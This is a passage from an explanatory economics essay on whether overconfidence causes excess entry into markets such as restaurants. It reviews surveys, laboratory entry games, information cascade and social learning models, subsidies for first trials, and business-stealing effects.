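| Has the skill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Lacks the skill | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Half of the 320 restaurants fail, although the signal was no more likely to mislead an unskilled person than a skilled one. There are so many more unskilled people that a few mistakes among them produce as many entrants as correct signals do among the skilled. Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone with a good signal has the skill:

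(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

An entrant who puts her chance of success at 50% is calibrated, but one who puts it at 80% has confused it with the accuracy of the signal and ignored the base rate of 20%. The 40 skilled people who stayed out also made a mistake, but they don't appear in business registers, so anyone who studies closures sees only the errors of people who entered.

Hogarth and Karelaia use a more general model in which skill varies continuously. People's estimates of their own skill are right on average but imperfectly correlated with their true skill, and they enter the market if their estimate implies a positive expected payoff. In simulations of a tough market, where only the most skilled 16% could succeed, 8% of entrants failed even when the correlation was 0.9. When the correlation was 0.5 and would-be founders underrated themselves by an average of 0.9 standard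 deviations, 22% of entrants still failed.

They also argue that a survey of active founders in a tough market will almost certainly find overconfidence, even if would-be founders as a whole are unbiased, because those who enter are disproportionately the ones whose estimates were too high. But entrants will be overconfident only if they take their estimates at face value. In the model, someone with an estimate of *x* has an expected skill of *ρx*, where *ρ* is the correlation between estimates and skill. If the correlation is 0.5 and her estimate is two standard deviations above the mean, she should expect to be only one above it, since an unusually high estimate is partly luck. Entrants who make this correction don't overrate themselves on average, while those who skip it make the same mistake as the restaurateur who believes the 80% estimate. Selection can therefore explain why so many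 founders fail, but it is still a mistake for them to expect to succeed more often than they do.

Hogarth and Karelaia reject the claim that society gains from overconfidence. If all 1,000 people in the example opened restaurants, the town would gain 40 good ones it would otherwise have missed, along with 640 more failures. That is 17 extra ventures for each extra success. A signal that was right 90% of the time would do better, giving 180 successes and 80 failures. This is a strong case for better judgement if better signals are available, but the model doesn't allow for cases where nobody can improve the signal without opening a restaurant. It also leaves out spillovers, so it can't rule out Nye's argument that a rare success may be worth more to society as a whole than the stakes of 17 ventures.

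### When an even chance is worth taking

A calibrated person who knows that she has a 50% chance may still be right to enter. Suppose the restaurant costs $100,000 and returns $150,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The average return is $75,000, so she should stay out. Any of three changes would make the bet worthwhile:

- **A larger prize.** If success returns $250,000, the average return is $125,000.
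- **A cheaper exit.** If she can sell the lease and equipment for $60,000 after a failure, the average return is $105,000.
- **Enjoyment of the work.** If running her own place is worth $30,000 to her whether or not it lasts, the total is again $105,000.

Founders often lose the least money if they quit before opening. In Cassar's sample 168 people gave up during preparation, and many of them had presumably lost far less than a failed business would have cost. Enjoyment also matters, because owners start businesses for different reasons, as Hurst and Pugsley (2011) found in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*. Low average earnings are easier to understand if some owners accept less income in return for independence. But founders can overestimate enjoyment too. *Overoptimistic Entrepreneurs* (2017) used German panel data and found that newly self-employed people expected to be more satisfied with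 their lives in five years' time than they turned out to be.

The same example shows why we can't tell from failure rates whether overconfidence caused entry. With a $250,000 prize, a founder enters whether she puts her chance of success at 50% or 80%, so overestimating it doesn't change her decision. With a $150,000 prize and no other benefits, she enters only if she puts her chance at 80%. Half of the restaurants fail in both cases.

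### How most people can rate themselves above average

Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people can believe they are better than the median without any error in reasoning, even though most people cannot be. Overplacement is therefore harder to prove than it looks.

If a health inspector passes 80 of 100 new restaurateurs, including all 50 in the better half and 30 in the worse half, someone who knows only that she passed has a 50-in-80 chance, or 62.5%, of being in the better half. When a researcher asks whether she is above average, "yes" is more likely to be true than "no". The 20 who failed know they are below average, but the other 80 will say they are above average without misreading the evidence.

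The result depends on asking a yes-or-no question. If the researcher asks for probabilities instead, 80 people say 62.5% and 20 say zero, which averages exactly 50%. A higher average would show that the group was overplacing itself. Too many extreme claims would also show overplacement. Anyone who says she is probably in the top 10% should have at least an even chance of being there, so no more than 20% of a calibrated group can say it.

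In the survey by Cooper and colleagues, 68% of owners gave their own business better odds than others like it. That share alone does not prove overconfidence, for the reason Benoît and Dubra give. The gap between the average odds, 8.1 out of 10 for their own businesses and 5.9 for others, is stronger evidence, because calibrated owners should on average give their own businesses the same odds as the group they belong to. But overconfidence may not explain the whole gap. The owners' businesses had already survived for about a year, and some owners may have taken "any business like yours" to include those that had closed. If a fifth had closed, an 81% chance for the survivors would be a 65% chance for the whole group, not far above the 59% that the owners gave.

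Benoît and Dubra later tested their own objection with the psychologist Don Moore. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2013), they gave people easy quizzes and used tests of overplacement that allow for rational inference. They still found more overplacement than rational people who understood the task and cared about money could have produced. The objection therefore defeats one proof of overplacement, but people do overplace themselves, at least on easy tasks. The quizzes do not show whether running a restaurant seems easy to people who have never done it.

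Overconfidence can also persist when people reason well. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, models people whose effort depends on how able they think they are, and whose effort in turn affects what they learn from the results. They can lose overconfidence and underconfidence at different speeds, so one may persist. The source of the error hardly matters for the economic argument, because a founder who misjudges her odds will make the same decision to open a restaurant whether or not her reasoning was sound.

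### What a decisive survey would ask

A survey could separate bias from selection by starting before people commit their money and including those who later decide against it. Researchers would ask each person for the probability of a definite event, such as still owning an open restaurant on a given date five years away. They would also ask separately for the chance of opening at all and the chance of lasting if opened. They would then follow everyone, including people who dropped out, and check how often the event happened for those who gave it an 80% chance.

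This design would distinguish the two explanations in the example of the 1,000 restaurateurs. Half of the 320 entrants would succeed under either explanation, but they would put their chances at 50% on average if only selection were at work and at 80% if they had ignored the base rate. Cassar's study comes closest to it, and its 33-point gap is the best survey evidence of bias here, though there is some doubt about how people understood the question.

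Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only that founders overrate their chances. To find out whether overconfidence leads them to start businesses, researchers would also have to ask each founder the lowest chance of success she would accept. A founder who thinks her chance is 80% when it is really 50%, and who would have accepted 40%, is overconfident, but she would have started the business even with an accurate estimate.

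Chwolka and Raith also point out that even if overconfidence did cause some people to start businesses, that would not mean most founders are overconfident. For example, if 100 people in a town of 1,000 are overconfident, and overconfidence doubles their chance of starting a business from 30% to 60%, 270 of the town's 330 founders are still not overconfident.

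## Laboratory experiments on market entry

Laboratory entry games can test step 3, that overconfidence causes people to start businesses, more directly than surveys can, because economists set the payoffs and change one thing at a time. The best-known experiment found a large effect, but two attempts to repeat it found little or none. Other experiments suggest that overconfidence draws people mainly into markets that look easy.

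### The original game

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, ran the game with eight groups of 12 to 16 people. Two of the groups were MBA students, and only two included women. Each round worked like this:

1. Every player starts with $10 and learns the market's capacity, *c*, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8.
2. All players decide at the same time whether to enter, and predict how many others will. A correct prediction earns a small reward.
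3. Players who stay out keep their $10.
4. The *c* highest-ranked entrants share $50. When the capacity is 4, they gain $20, $15, $10 and $5. Every other entrant loses $10.

Players' ranks were random in 12 of the 24 rounds and depended on skill in the other 12. The researchers measured skill with puzzles in two groups and with a quiz on sports and current events in the rest. The players took the test after making all their decisions, so they were betting on how well they would do. A taste for gambling can't explain a difference between the two kinds of round, because the same people played both.

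If *E* people enter and *E* is at least *c*, the industry's total profit is

50 − 10(*E* − *c*)

Each entrant beyond the market's capacity therefore costs the industry $10, and its total profit reaches zero when there are five too many. Under random ranking, that profit averaged $16.87 a round, which implies about 3.3 entrants too many. Under skill ranking, it averaged minus $1.56, which implies about 5.2 too many, so nearly two more people entered when they were betting on their own skill.

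The evidence of overconfidence is that the same people stopped entering sooner in the random rounds. The small loss alone doesn't show it, because players who judged the odds correctly and didn't mind risk would keep entering until the average profit fell to about zero.

Camerer and Lovallo used the players' predictions to check another explanation, that players entered because they expected few rivals. Someone who predicts *F* entrants expects the average entrant to earn [50 − 10(*F* − *c*)]/*F*. If the capacity *c* is 4 and a player predicts 10 entrants, she expects the average entrant to lose $1. If she enters anyway, she probably thinks she will rank above the average entrant. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that most of the extra entry came from this kind of overconfidence rather than from underestimating the number of rivals.

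### Reference group neglect

Four of the groups answered an ordinary invitation to earn money in an experiment. The invitation to the other four warned that their pay would depend on their knowledge of sports and current events, so it probably attracted people who thought they were good at trivia. Under skill ranking, the industry made an average profit of $10.83 in the groups without this notice and an average loss of $13.13 in the groups that had it. (These two figures average minus $1.15 rather than the published minus $1.56, a discrepancy too small to affect the result.)

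Camerer and Lovallo used the term "reference group neglect" for the mistake of overlooking that rivals also chose to compete because they think they are skilled. A woman may be right that she cooks better than nine in ten of her friends and still be an average restaurateur, because the other owners also cook better than most of their friends. Her mistake is about the competition, so an accurate view of her own cooking wouldn't correct it.

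Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, found a similar habit outside the laboratory. They studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but hadn't, and players in an entry experiment. All three groups explained their decisions mainly by their own competence or incompetence and paid little attention to the strength of the competition. Ignoring rivals can therefore draw people into a market or keep them out. Someone who knows she is bad at bookkeeping, for example, may stay out without considering that most of her competitors are bad at it too.

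### Two attempts to repeat the result

Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the game with equal numbers of men and women. Their first experiment, with 118 people in New Zealand, followed the original closely but used mazes instead of puzzles. Their second, with 112 people in the Czech Republic, used an addition test instead of sports trivia, at which men tend to do better.

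In New Zealand the average industry profit was $29.27 under random ranking and $26.15 under skill ranking. In the Czech Republic it was 235 crowns and 207 crowns, in a game where each surplus entrant cost the industry 100 crowns. Neither difference was statistically significant. Dividing the fall in profit by the cost of a surplus entrant puts all three experiments on the same scale:

| Extra entrants per round when skill decided the ranks | Original | New Zealand | Czech Republic |
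|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Groups without notice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Groups with notice | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The effect was about a sixth of its original size, but it may not be zero, since entry rose slightly in both experiments. In the six New Zealand groups that took the quiz, a difference as large as the one observed would arise about 8% of the time if skill ranking had no effect.

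Mentioning trivia in the invitation also did not increase entry in New Zealand. Women who answered the invitation that mentioned trivia entered in 27% of their decisions, compared with 43% for women who answered the ordinary one. The rates for men were 48% and 45%. Among participants recruited with the trivia notice, women scored lower on the quiz than men, so their caution was sensible.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding doesn't hold in mixed groups, but their data don't show that including women made the difference. If overconfident men had produced the original result, the men in the new experiments should have responded to skill ranking more strongly than the women did, but in both countries men and women responded about equally. The new experiments also took place in other countries, two decades later and without MBA students, as Danková and Servátka acknowledge.

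The original result was also less certain than its statistics suggested. Camerer and Lovallo compared 96 rounds of each kind, but those rounds came from only eight groups, and people who entered often in one round probably did so in the next. Together, the three experiments suggest that betting on one's own skill can increase entry, but not that the increase is usually large.

### Random error and wishful thinking

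Excess entry can also come from the random errors of judgement that Hogarth and Karelaia modelled. Suppose 14 people consider a market in which four could make a profit, and each misjudges her prospects one time in five. On average, two of the ten who should stay out will enter and 0.8 of the four who should enter will stay out, so the market gets 5.2 entrants instead of four. If there were room for ten, the same error rate would produce 8.8 entrants, which is too few. Overconfidence would push entry up in both markets, so researchers can separate the two causes by comparing markets with room for different numbers of entrants.

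In *Entrepreneurial failure*, Artinger and Powell (2016) tested both explanations in an experiment. According to a summary by Warwick Business School, excess entry was significantly greater in markets like those entrepreneurs face than in other markets, and both confidence and random error helped explain it. Better calibration would therefore remove only part of the excess.

Another possible cause is optimism in the form of wishful thinking. Heger and Papageorge (2015), in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, tried to separate it from overconfidence with 125 people in a laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis. In the simplest version, a computerised jar holds one white ball and one black one, and a player states the chance of drawing white. She earns more for accurate answers. The researchers then changed the task in three ways:

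- To measure optimism, they gave her a better chance of a $10 bonus if the ball was white.
- To measure overconfidence, they removed the bonus and asked her an IQ question. A correct answer added a white ball to the jar, but she didn't learn whether she was right.
- To imitate a business, they used the bonus and the question together.

The bonus alone did not change the average answer, although some people became more hopeful and others less. Optimism and overconfidence tended to go together. People whose estimates rose 10 percentage points more than others' because of the bonus typically showed 6.6 points more overconfidence. Heger and Papageorge warn that researchers who measure only the combined task will mistake some optimism for overconfidence. In 29% of cases, people were classified differently (as overconfident, underconfident or neither) on the combined task than on the IQ question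 alone.

That percentage probably overstates the problem, because the method can classify a calibrated person as biased. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she answered correctly. The chance of white is 67% if she was right and 50% if she was wrong, so she should estimate it at 60%. That estimate makes her look underconfident if she was right and overconfident if she was wrong. Such errors cancel out across many people, but they make individual classifications unreliable.

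Livingston (2018) complained on his blog that a paper with "restaurant" in its title had "no food, and no location, location, location". The jar makes bias easier to measure, because the researcher knows the true odds, which nobody knows for a real restaurant. But it can't show how much of a real restaurateur's confidence comes from wishful thinking. An adviser would need to know this, because a frank report on a restaurateur's cooking won't help her if her mistake is expecting the neighbourhood to boom.

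### Easy markets and hard ones

Whether people overrate or underrate themselves depends partly on how hard the task is. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that, in many experiments, people underestimate their own scores on easy tasks but believe they did better than others, whereas on hard tasks they overestimate their scores but believe they did worse.

Imperfect information alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a woman expects most people to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be easy and everyone scores 8. She can't be sure of her answers, so she guesses that she scored 7. She knows even less about how the others did, so she guesses 6 for them. She underestimates her own score but still thinks she did better than the others. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 2, she might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, for the same reason.

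Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, tested how the difficulty of a task affects entry. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, each with ten questions, and asked them to choose which to compete on. In each group of 40, one competition had a $90 prize and the other $45. People who ranked higher among those who chose the same quiz received more tickets in a draw for the prize. If only the size of the prize had mattered, about two-thirds of people would have chosen the $90 competition, whichever quiz it was for.

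Instead, 107 people chose the easy quiz and 53 chose the hard one. The easy quiz attracted 70% of people when it had the larger prize and 64% when it had the smaller one. Overcrowding reduced the average value of competing on it to $2.52 a person, compared with $5.09 on the hard quiz, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch. Participants had expected the easy quiz to be more popular, but they underestimated by how much.

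In a second experiment, another 160 people could take a small gamble instead of competing. Only 24 did so, while 103 chose the easy quiz and 33 the hard one. Half of the participants had to estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing, but this didn't make the easy quiz less popular. Cain and colleagues conclude that people think about their rivals but misjudge them. They cite an earlier experiment in which too many people still entered easy contests after 12 rounds with full feedback, so practice may not correct the mistake.

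The experiments are better evidence that people crowd into easy markets than of why they do so. Beliefs about relative standing were related to the choice of quiz, while beliefs about absolute scores had no clear effect after the researchers accounted for the prize and the expected competition. But in the second experiment, the model based on relative standing correctly predicted 75.7% of entrants' choices, which is no better than guessing that all of them would pick the easy quiz, as 103 of the 136 did. Some people may simply prefer questions they can answer.

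### Restaurants and new technology

Restaurants look like an easy market. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries. Eating and drinking places ranked fourth easiest of 118 industries. Most people have cooked and eaten out, but few have seen a restaurant's accounts, so the experiments suggest that many will think they could run one better than their competitors.

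It is less clear that this produces too many restaurants. Across all the industries, those that people rated easier had more new firms for their size. But eating and drinking places had 446 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones, compared with 426 in metal mining, which people rated third hardest, and 715 among gift shops. The Columbus records also showed no sign that restaurants failed more often in crowded districts. Even a high rate of entry wouldn't prove overcrowding, since many newcomers may be replacing businesses that have closed.

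The finding about hard markets is a bigger problem for the case for overconfidence. Nye's argument depends on rare successes that create new industries, and those successes usually come from work that most people find difficult. If overconfidence leads people to open cafés and gift shops, it adds competitors in markets where one more attempt teaches the public little. A person who would have been good at a difficult new technology may stay out because she assumes everyone else is better at it.

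The people who do enter hard markets may not be especially overconfident about their rank. The average scores and estimates that Cain and colleagues published make it possible to compare how far entrants thought they were above the average participant with how far they really were:

| Experiment and quiz chosen | Thought they beat the average by | Really beat it by |
|---|---|---|
| First, easy quiz | 0.3 questions | −0.2 questions |
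| First, hard quiz | 0.5 questions | 0.6 questions |
| Second, easy quiz | 0.6 questions | 0.1 questions |
| Second, hard quiz | 0.2 questions | 0.4 questions |

People who chose the easy quiz overestimated how well they did relative to others by about half a question. Those who chose the hard quiz were better than average and judged their advantage roughly correctly. If founders resemble these participants, the people who enter the difficult markets where the public might gain most are fairly realistic about their ability.

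However, the same people greatly overestimated their absolute scores on the hard quiz. In the second experiment they thought they had answered 5.3 questions correctly, but they had answered only 2.3. This made little difference in a contest where only rank counted, but it could matter a great deal to an inventor, who must first judge whether her device will work at all and may have no rivals to compare herself with. Overestimation might lead her to try, much as it may have kept Kahneman's Canadian inventors going after experts told them to stop. Cain and colleagues cite Bolger, Pulford and Colman's *Market Entry Decisions* (2008), an experiment with 96 people, to support the idea that entrepreneurs overestimate their absolute performance. Quiz contests therefore show that overplacement is a poor source of new technology, but they don't rule out a useful role for overestimation.

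### Games without customers

None of these results shows whether extra entry benefits society, because the payoff rules determine the answer in advance. In Camerer and Lovallo's game, each surplus entrant loses $10 and nobody gains from it, so extra entry can only reduce the group's total winnings. In Cain and colleagues' first experiment, the two prizes totaled $135 for each group of 40 whichever quiz people chose, so crowding into the easy quiz only moved expected winnings from some participants to others.

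Real markets differ from both. A surplus restaurant spends money on rent, equipment and labour, but it may also lower prices for diners or show the next owner that there is no demand for Ethiopian food on that street. These gains and losses are the spillovers *S* and *F* in the earlier formula, which most entry games set to zero.

Seale and Olson (2001), in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, came closer, though their game still had no customers. They added what population ecologists call legitimation, in which the public comes to accept a new kind of firm as more of them appear. Without legitimation, the number of entrants stayed close to the market's capacity, even when players differed from one another or didn't know the capacity exactly. With it, players found it much harder to coordinate.

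To test whether overconfidence benefits society, researchers would need a game in which customers gain from competition and later players can watch early entrants fail before deciding whether to copy, improve or avoid the idea. They could then compare everyone's total earnings in groups of overconfident players and in groups who knew their true odds.

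## Economic models of who gains from overconfident entry

Economic models can add the customers, lenders and later founders that the laboratory games left out. The models reach opposite conclusions about overconfident entry because they include different effects on other people. An overconfident founder tends to help others when she tests something many of them could copy, and to harm them when she mostly takes customers from rivals or borrows money she is unlikely to repay.

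### How calibrated people can copy a mistake

Bernardo and Welch (2001) formally modeled the case for overconfidence in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*. Their model starts from the information cascade, in which people who weigh the evidence correctly copy earlier choices and ignore their own information.

Suppose founders decide one after another whether to open on the north or south side of a town. Each side is equally likely to be the better one. Every founder does her own research, which points to the better side 70% of the time. She can see where earlier founders opened, but not what their research found or how their businesses are doing. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own research.

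1. The first founder has only her own research, so she follows it.
2. The second can work out what the first one found. If her own research disagrees, the evidence is balanced and she follows her own. Her choice therefore reveals what she found too.
3. If both chose the north, a third founder whose research points south has two findings against one. The north is still 70% likely to be better, so she opens there.
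4. The third founder would have chosen the north whatever she found, so the fourth learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. Everyone after her opens in the north as well.

The first two founders are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their findings cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The share of wrong cascades is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%.

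Copying is sensible for each founder, who would be wrong 30% of the time if she relied on her own research. But a thousand founders may then rely on the findings of just two. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people would eventually settle on the right option if they could see one another's private information as well as their choices.

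Better information can also make the group worse off. If a public forecast is right 71% of the time, every founder, including the first, will follow it even when her own research disagrees. They will then all be wrong 29% of the time, compared with 15.5% for a typical cascade without the forecast. A calibrated adviser that everyone consults could have the same effect, which gives some support to step 5 of the argument.

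### How overconfident founders reveal what they know

Bernardo and Welch included people in their model who put too much weight on their own information, a form of overprecision, and called them entrepreneurs. Because these people follow their own research even when it disagrees with the crowd, later founders can learn from their choices. The model assumes everyone knows who the overconfident people are. Otherwise, later founders couldn't tell a choice based on private research from a copied one.

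Suppose the third founder in the example is overconfident and the rest are calibrated. If the first two chose the north and her research points south, she opens in the south. The north is then ahead by only one finding, so the fourth founder has a reason to use her own research. This one overconfident founder reduces the share of wrong cascades from 15.5% to 12.5%. In a town with 1,000 founders, about 30 fewer choose the wrong side on average.

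When the first two founders agree, the overconfident founder who doesn't copy them is wrong 30% of the time, about twice as often as if she had. Her extra mistakes outweigh the others' gains in a group of seven or fewer, but a group of eight or more makes fewer mistakes in total.

If everyone were overconfident, nobody would learn from anyone else and each person would be wrong 30% of the time. The best share of overconfident people is therefore somewhere between none and all. According to Bernardo and Welch, it depends on the size of the group, the accuracy of private information and the degree of overconfidence. They wanted to explain why overconfidence survives. Groups with some overconfident members make better choices, but the overconfident members fail more often, so the share that persists need not be the best share for the group.

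Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, explain that a modestly overconfident person in Bernardo and Welch's model still gives some weight to earlier choices, so a long enough run of matching choices will persuade her, and a wrong cascade can last forever. The group is certain to find the right answer eventually only if some members are so overconfident that they ignore the crowd completely. In Bernardo and Welch's simulations of that extreme case, the best share of such people appeared to shrink towards zero as the group grew.

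Peres and colleagues proved a more exact result for a similar model in which nobody knows who is ignoring the crowd. The best number of people who should do so grows with the logarithm of the group's size. When private information is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that roughly the first 24 people should follow their own information, and each later person, in position *t*, should do so with a probability of about 24/*t*. That adds up to about 113 people in a group of 1,000 and about 168 in a group of 10,000. The formula describes what is best in the long run, so these numbers are only a rough guide for groups of this size. But they suggest that a large economy needs only a small minority of people who ignore everyone else.

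A little self-trust can also be useful when the evidence is balanced, since a founder then loses nothing by following her own research. The 15.5% figure assumes that founders do this. If they tossed a coin instead, 24.7% of cascades would be wrong under Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, because a second founder who copied the first by chance could start a cascade based on a single finding.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, studied a related error, in which people judge their own information correctly but underrate everyone else's. In their model, private information is occasionally very strong. The chance that it leaves someone with less than a small probability *q* of being wrong is roughly proportional to *q* to the power *α*, so a higher *α* means that strong information is rarer. If people overestimate *α*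 for others' information by less than 1, the group makes a finite number of mistakes on average, even if people keep choosing forever. If they overestimate it by 1 or more, they never settle on one choice. If they underestimate it, they may all settle on the wrong one.

Most people may already give their own information this extra weight. Arieli and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 experiments in which participants would have earned more by giving more weight to other people's choices. *Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) reviews laboratory studies in which cascades started later than the theory predicts and people often broke short ones. When a new cascade replaced a wrong one, it was often right. If ordinary people already break cascades, unusually overconfident founders add less than the theory suggests.

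March and Ziegelmeyer also show that the benefit depends on how well observers understand one another. Differences in how people weigh evidence improve what the group learns when its members know how others tend to weigh it. If they know only how often each choice is right overall, the improvement is small, and they may become extremely confident in the wrong answer.

Institutions can draw out private information without anyone being overconfident. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges could not follow the senior ones.

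The main weakness of cascade models for restaurants is their assumption that later founders can't see earlier founders' results. Anyone can walk past a restaurant at eight in the evening and count the empty tables. But if nobody has opened a particular kind of restaurant before, the first founder to try it has no earlier results to look at.

### Ten founders and an untried trade

Suppose ten founders choose in turn between two trades. The known trade pays each of them 1. The new one pays 2 if it is good and nothing if it isn't, and one attempt is enough to find out. If nobody tries the new trade, the founders earn 10 in total.

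If the first founder tries the new trade and it is good, the other nine copy her and they all earn 2, for a total of 20. If it is bad, she earns nothing and the rest earn 9. With a probability *p* that the trade is good, the expected total is

20*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 11*p*

This is more than 10 when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The first founder expects to earn only 2*p*, so a calibrated founder who cares only about her own earnings will not try unless *p* is above 50%. When *p* is between 9% and 50%, the group would gain from a trial, but such a founder will not make one.

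| | 30% chance that the new trade is good | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total without a trial | 10 | 10 |
| Expected total with a trial | 12.3 | 9.22 |
| First founder's expected gain or loss | −0.4 | −0.96 |
| Other nine founders' expected gain | 2.7 | 0.18 |

A founder who believes the chance of success is 60% enters whether the true chance is 30% or 2%. Her mistake raises the group's expected earnings by 2.3 at 30% and lowers them by 0.78 at 2%. The other nine gain on average in both cases, so their gains don't show that the trial was worth making for the group.

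In this example, overconfidence would be useful if a founder multiplied every true chance by 5.5. She would then enter whenever the true chance was above 1/11, which is exactly when the group gains. Her estimates would be far too high, but she would still tell better ideas from worse ones. In the survey by Cooper and colleagues, owners' optimism was almost unrelated to their preparation, which suggests that many founders resemble the founder who puts her chance at 60% whatever the facts are.

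In practice one trial rarely settles the question, since a good idea can fail because the first owner was a poor manager. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models people who choose in turn between two options of unknown quality, see all earlier results and don't experiment for the sake of those who come later. Even if they are unbiased, there is a substantial chance that nearly all of them will choose the worse option, and pessimism, whether slight or severe, doesn't help. Early bad luck makes the better option look poor, so people stop trying it. Software that always picks the option with the best record so far can get stuck in the same way.

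Optimism does help. Banihashem and colleagues found that "a small fraction of optimists goes a long way", and that the group's losses from getting stuck shrink exponentially as the optimists become more optimistic. But these optimists are unusual, because they are optimistic about an option only while it has a short record, and become more realistic as results accumulate. They would try opening the first Ethiopian restaurant in a town and perhaps the second, but they would not expect to succeed where 50 others had failed.

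Some markets hardly need even these optimists. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites research showing that people who always choose what looks best can learn well if their circumstances differ enough, or if very many options are nearly as good as the best. Restaurants may meet both conditions. Founders differ in skills, savings and neighbourhoods, so an idea that is a bad bet for most may be a good one for somebody. Many menus may also be nearly as good as the best one, so a town can have good restaurants without finding it.

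The founders in these examples act in a fixed order. If they could choose when to act, each would prefer to wait for someone else to take the risk, which would make trials even rarer. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) identifies an exception, which arises when founders can see that a rival is still trying an idea but not how well she is doing. She may continue to convince them that the idea works, so that they will try it and she can learn from their results. This can cause too much experimentation, even without overconfidence.

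### Paying for the first trial

Suppose the public pays 0.5 to the first person who tries the new trade. If the chance of success is 30%, a calibrated founder expects 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 she could earn in the known trade, so she enters. If the chance is 2%, she expects 0.54 and stays out. The payment therefore attracts the useful trial but not the wasteful one, whereas a founder who believes her chance is 60% would enter in both cases, even without the payment.

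This partly answers Nye's objection that governments are no better than private people at picking businesses. Here officials don't need to know the chance of success, because a calibrated founder who does know it decides whether the payment is enough. They still have to recognise which trades are new, and interest groups will press them to define "new" broadly. A payment of 0.5 attracts founders only when the chance of success is above 25%, so it misses trials between 9% and 25% that would benefit the group. Attracting those as well would take a payment of 9/11, or about 0.82.

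Frazier and colleagues modeled payments of this kind in general terms, with a far-sighted planner who pays short-sighted people to choose uncertain options. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015) extends their model to people who value money differently. In the restaurant example, a payment of 0.5 might matter a great deal to a founder with no savings and little to a rich one, so it could attract the first at a 20% chance and fail to attract the second at 30%.

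The subsidy works less well if founders are overconfident. Someone who has a 2% chance of success but believes it is 30% would stay out without the subsidy but enters with it, and someone who already believes her chance is 60% is paid to do what she would have done anyway. *Staged Entry* (2025) cites a finding by Melcangi and Turen that fixed payments to start-ups can worsen inefficient entry when founders lack information and make mistakes. So although a subsidy can replace overconfidence, combining the two may be worse than either alone.

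Paying founders 0.5 of public money per attempt could also encourage sham trials. Somebody may put up a sign, serve a few meals, collect the money and go back to the known trade. The public would then have paid without learning whether the new trade is good, and the other nine founders could mistake the closure for proof that it is bad. At a 30% chance, they would then miss out on a real trial by one of them, which would have raised their combined expected earnings by 2.

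Officials could make shams less attractive by paying only after a year of normal trading, or by requiring the founder to publish her accounts, since the public is paying for the information. They could also reward success instead of effort. A success is worth 1 to each of the other nine founders, so they could offer the first founder a prize of 9 for succeeding. She would then expect to receive 11*p*, and a calibrated founder would enter exactly when *p* was above 1/11. A sham would earn nothing. But the prize would have to be large, and an overconfident founder would still overrate her chance of winning it.

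Patents work partly like such a prize, but they don't protect someone who discovers that a familiar product will sell in a new place. *Economic Development as Self-Discovery* (Hausmann and Rodrik, 2002) builds on this problem a theory of why some poor countries fail to grow. Nobody knows in advance whether a country can produce cut flowers, soccer balls or software cheaply. In their model, an entrepreneur must set up a firm to find out. She then has a temporary monopoly, after which anyone can copy her and her extra profit disappears. If the monopoly is short, too few people try.

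Hausmann and Rodrik find a second fault in an unregulated market: too many mediocre activities stay in business during the monopoly period. The best policy in their model is to encourage attempts at first and then concentrate production in the activities that turned out well. They offer suggestive evidence that South Korea and Taiwan supported new industries while disciplining firms with high costs, and that Latin American countries often gave the support without the discipline. By the same logic, a restaurant subsidy should pay for a trial and not for keeping a failed restaurant open.

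### Entrants that take customers from their rivals

The models so far mostly leave out competition. In the ten-founder example, each founder earns 2 from a good trade no matter how many others copy her. In real markets, copying reduces profits, and a founder who opens in a crowded market may get most of her income from customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that this can lead to too many firms even if nobody is overconfident. They call it the business-stealing effect. It requires three conditions: each firm pays a fixed cost to set up, prices are above the cost of making one more unit, and existing firms sell less when another one enters. The change in society's total gain when one more firm enters is approximately

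*π* + *N* × *m* × Δ*q*

Here *π* is the entrant's profit, *N* is the number of existing firms, *m* is their margin on each sale and Δ*q* is the change in how much each of them sells. The entrant considers only *π*. Since Δ*q* is negative, her entry can be profitable and still leave society worse off.

Suppose a district has nine pizzerias that each sell 100 pizzas a day at a margin of $10. A tenth would cost $850 a day in rent and wages. If it opens, total sales rise from 900 to 920 and each pizzeria sells 92. The price stays the same, and the 20 extra sales go to people who were barely willing to pay it.

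- The tenth pizzeria earns $920 from its sales, which leaves a profit of $70.
- The other nine each sell eight fewer pizzas and together lose $720.
- Society is therefore $650 a day worse off: it spends $850 to gain 20 pizzas worth $200 more than they cost to make.

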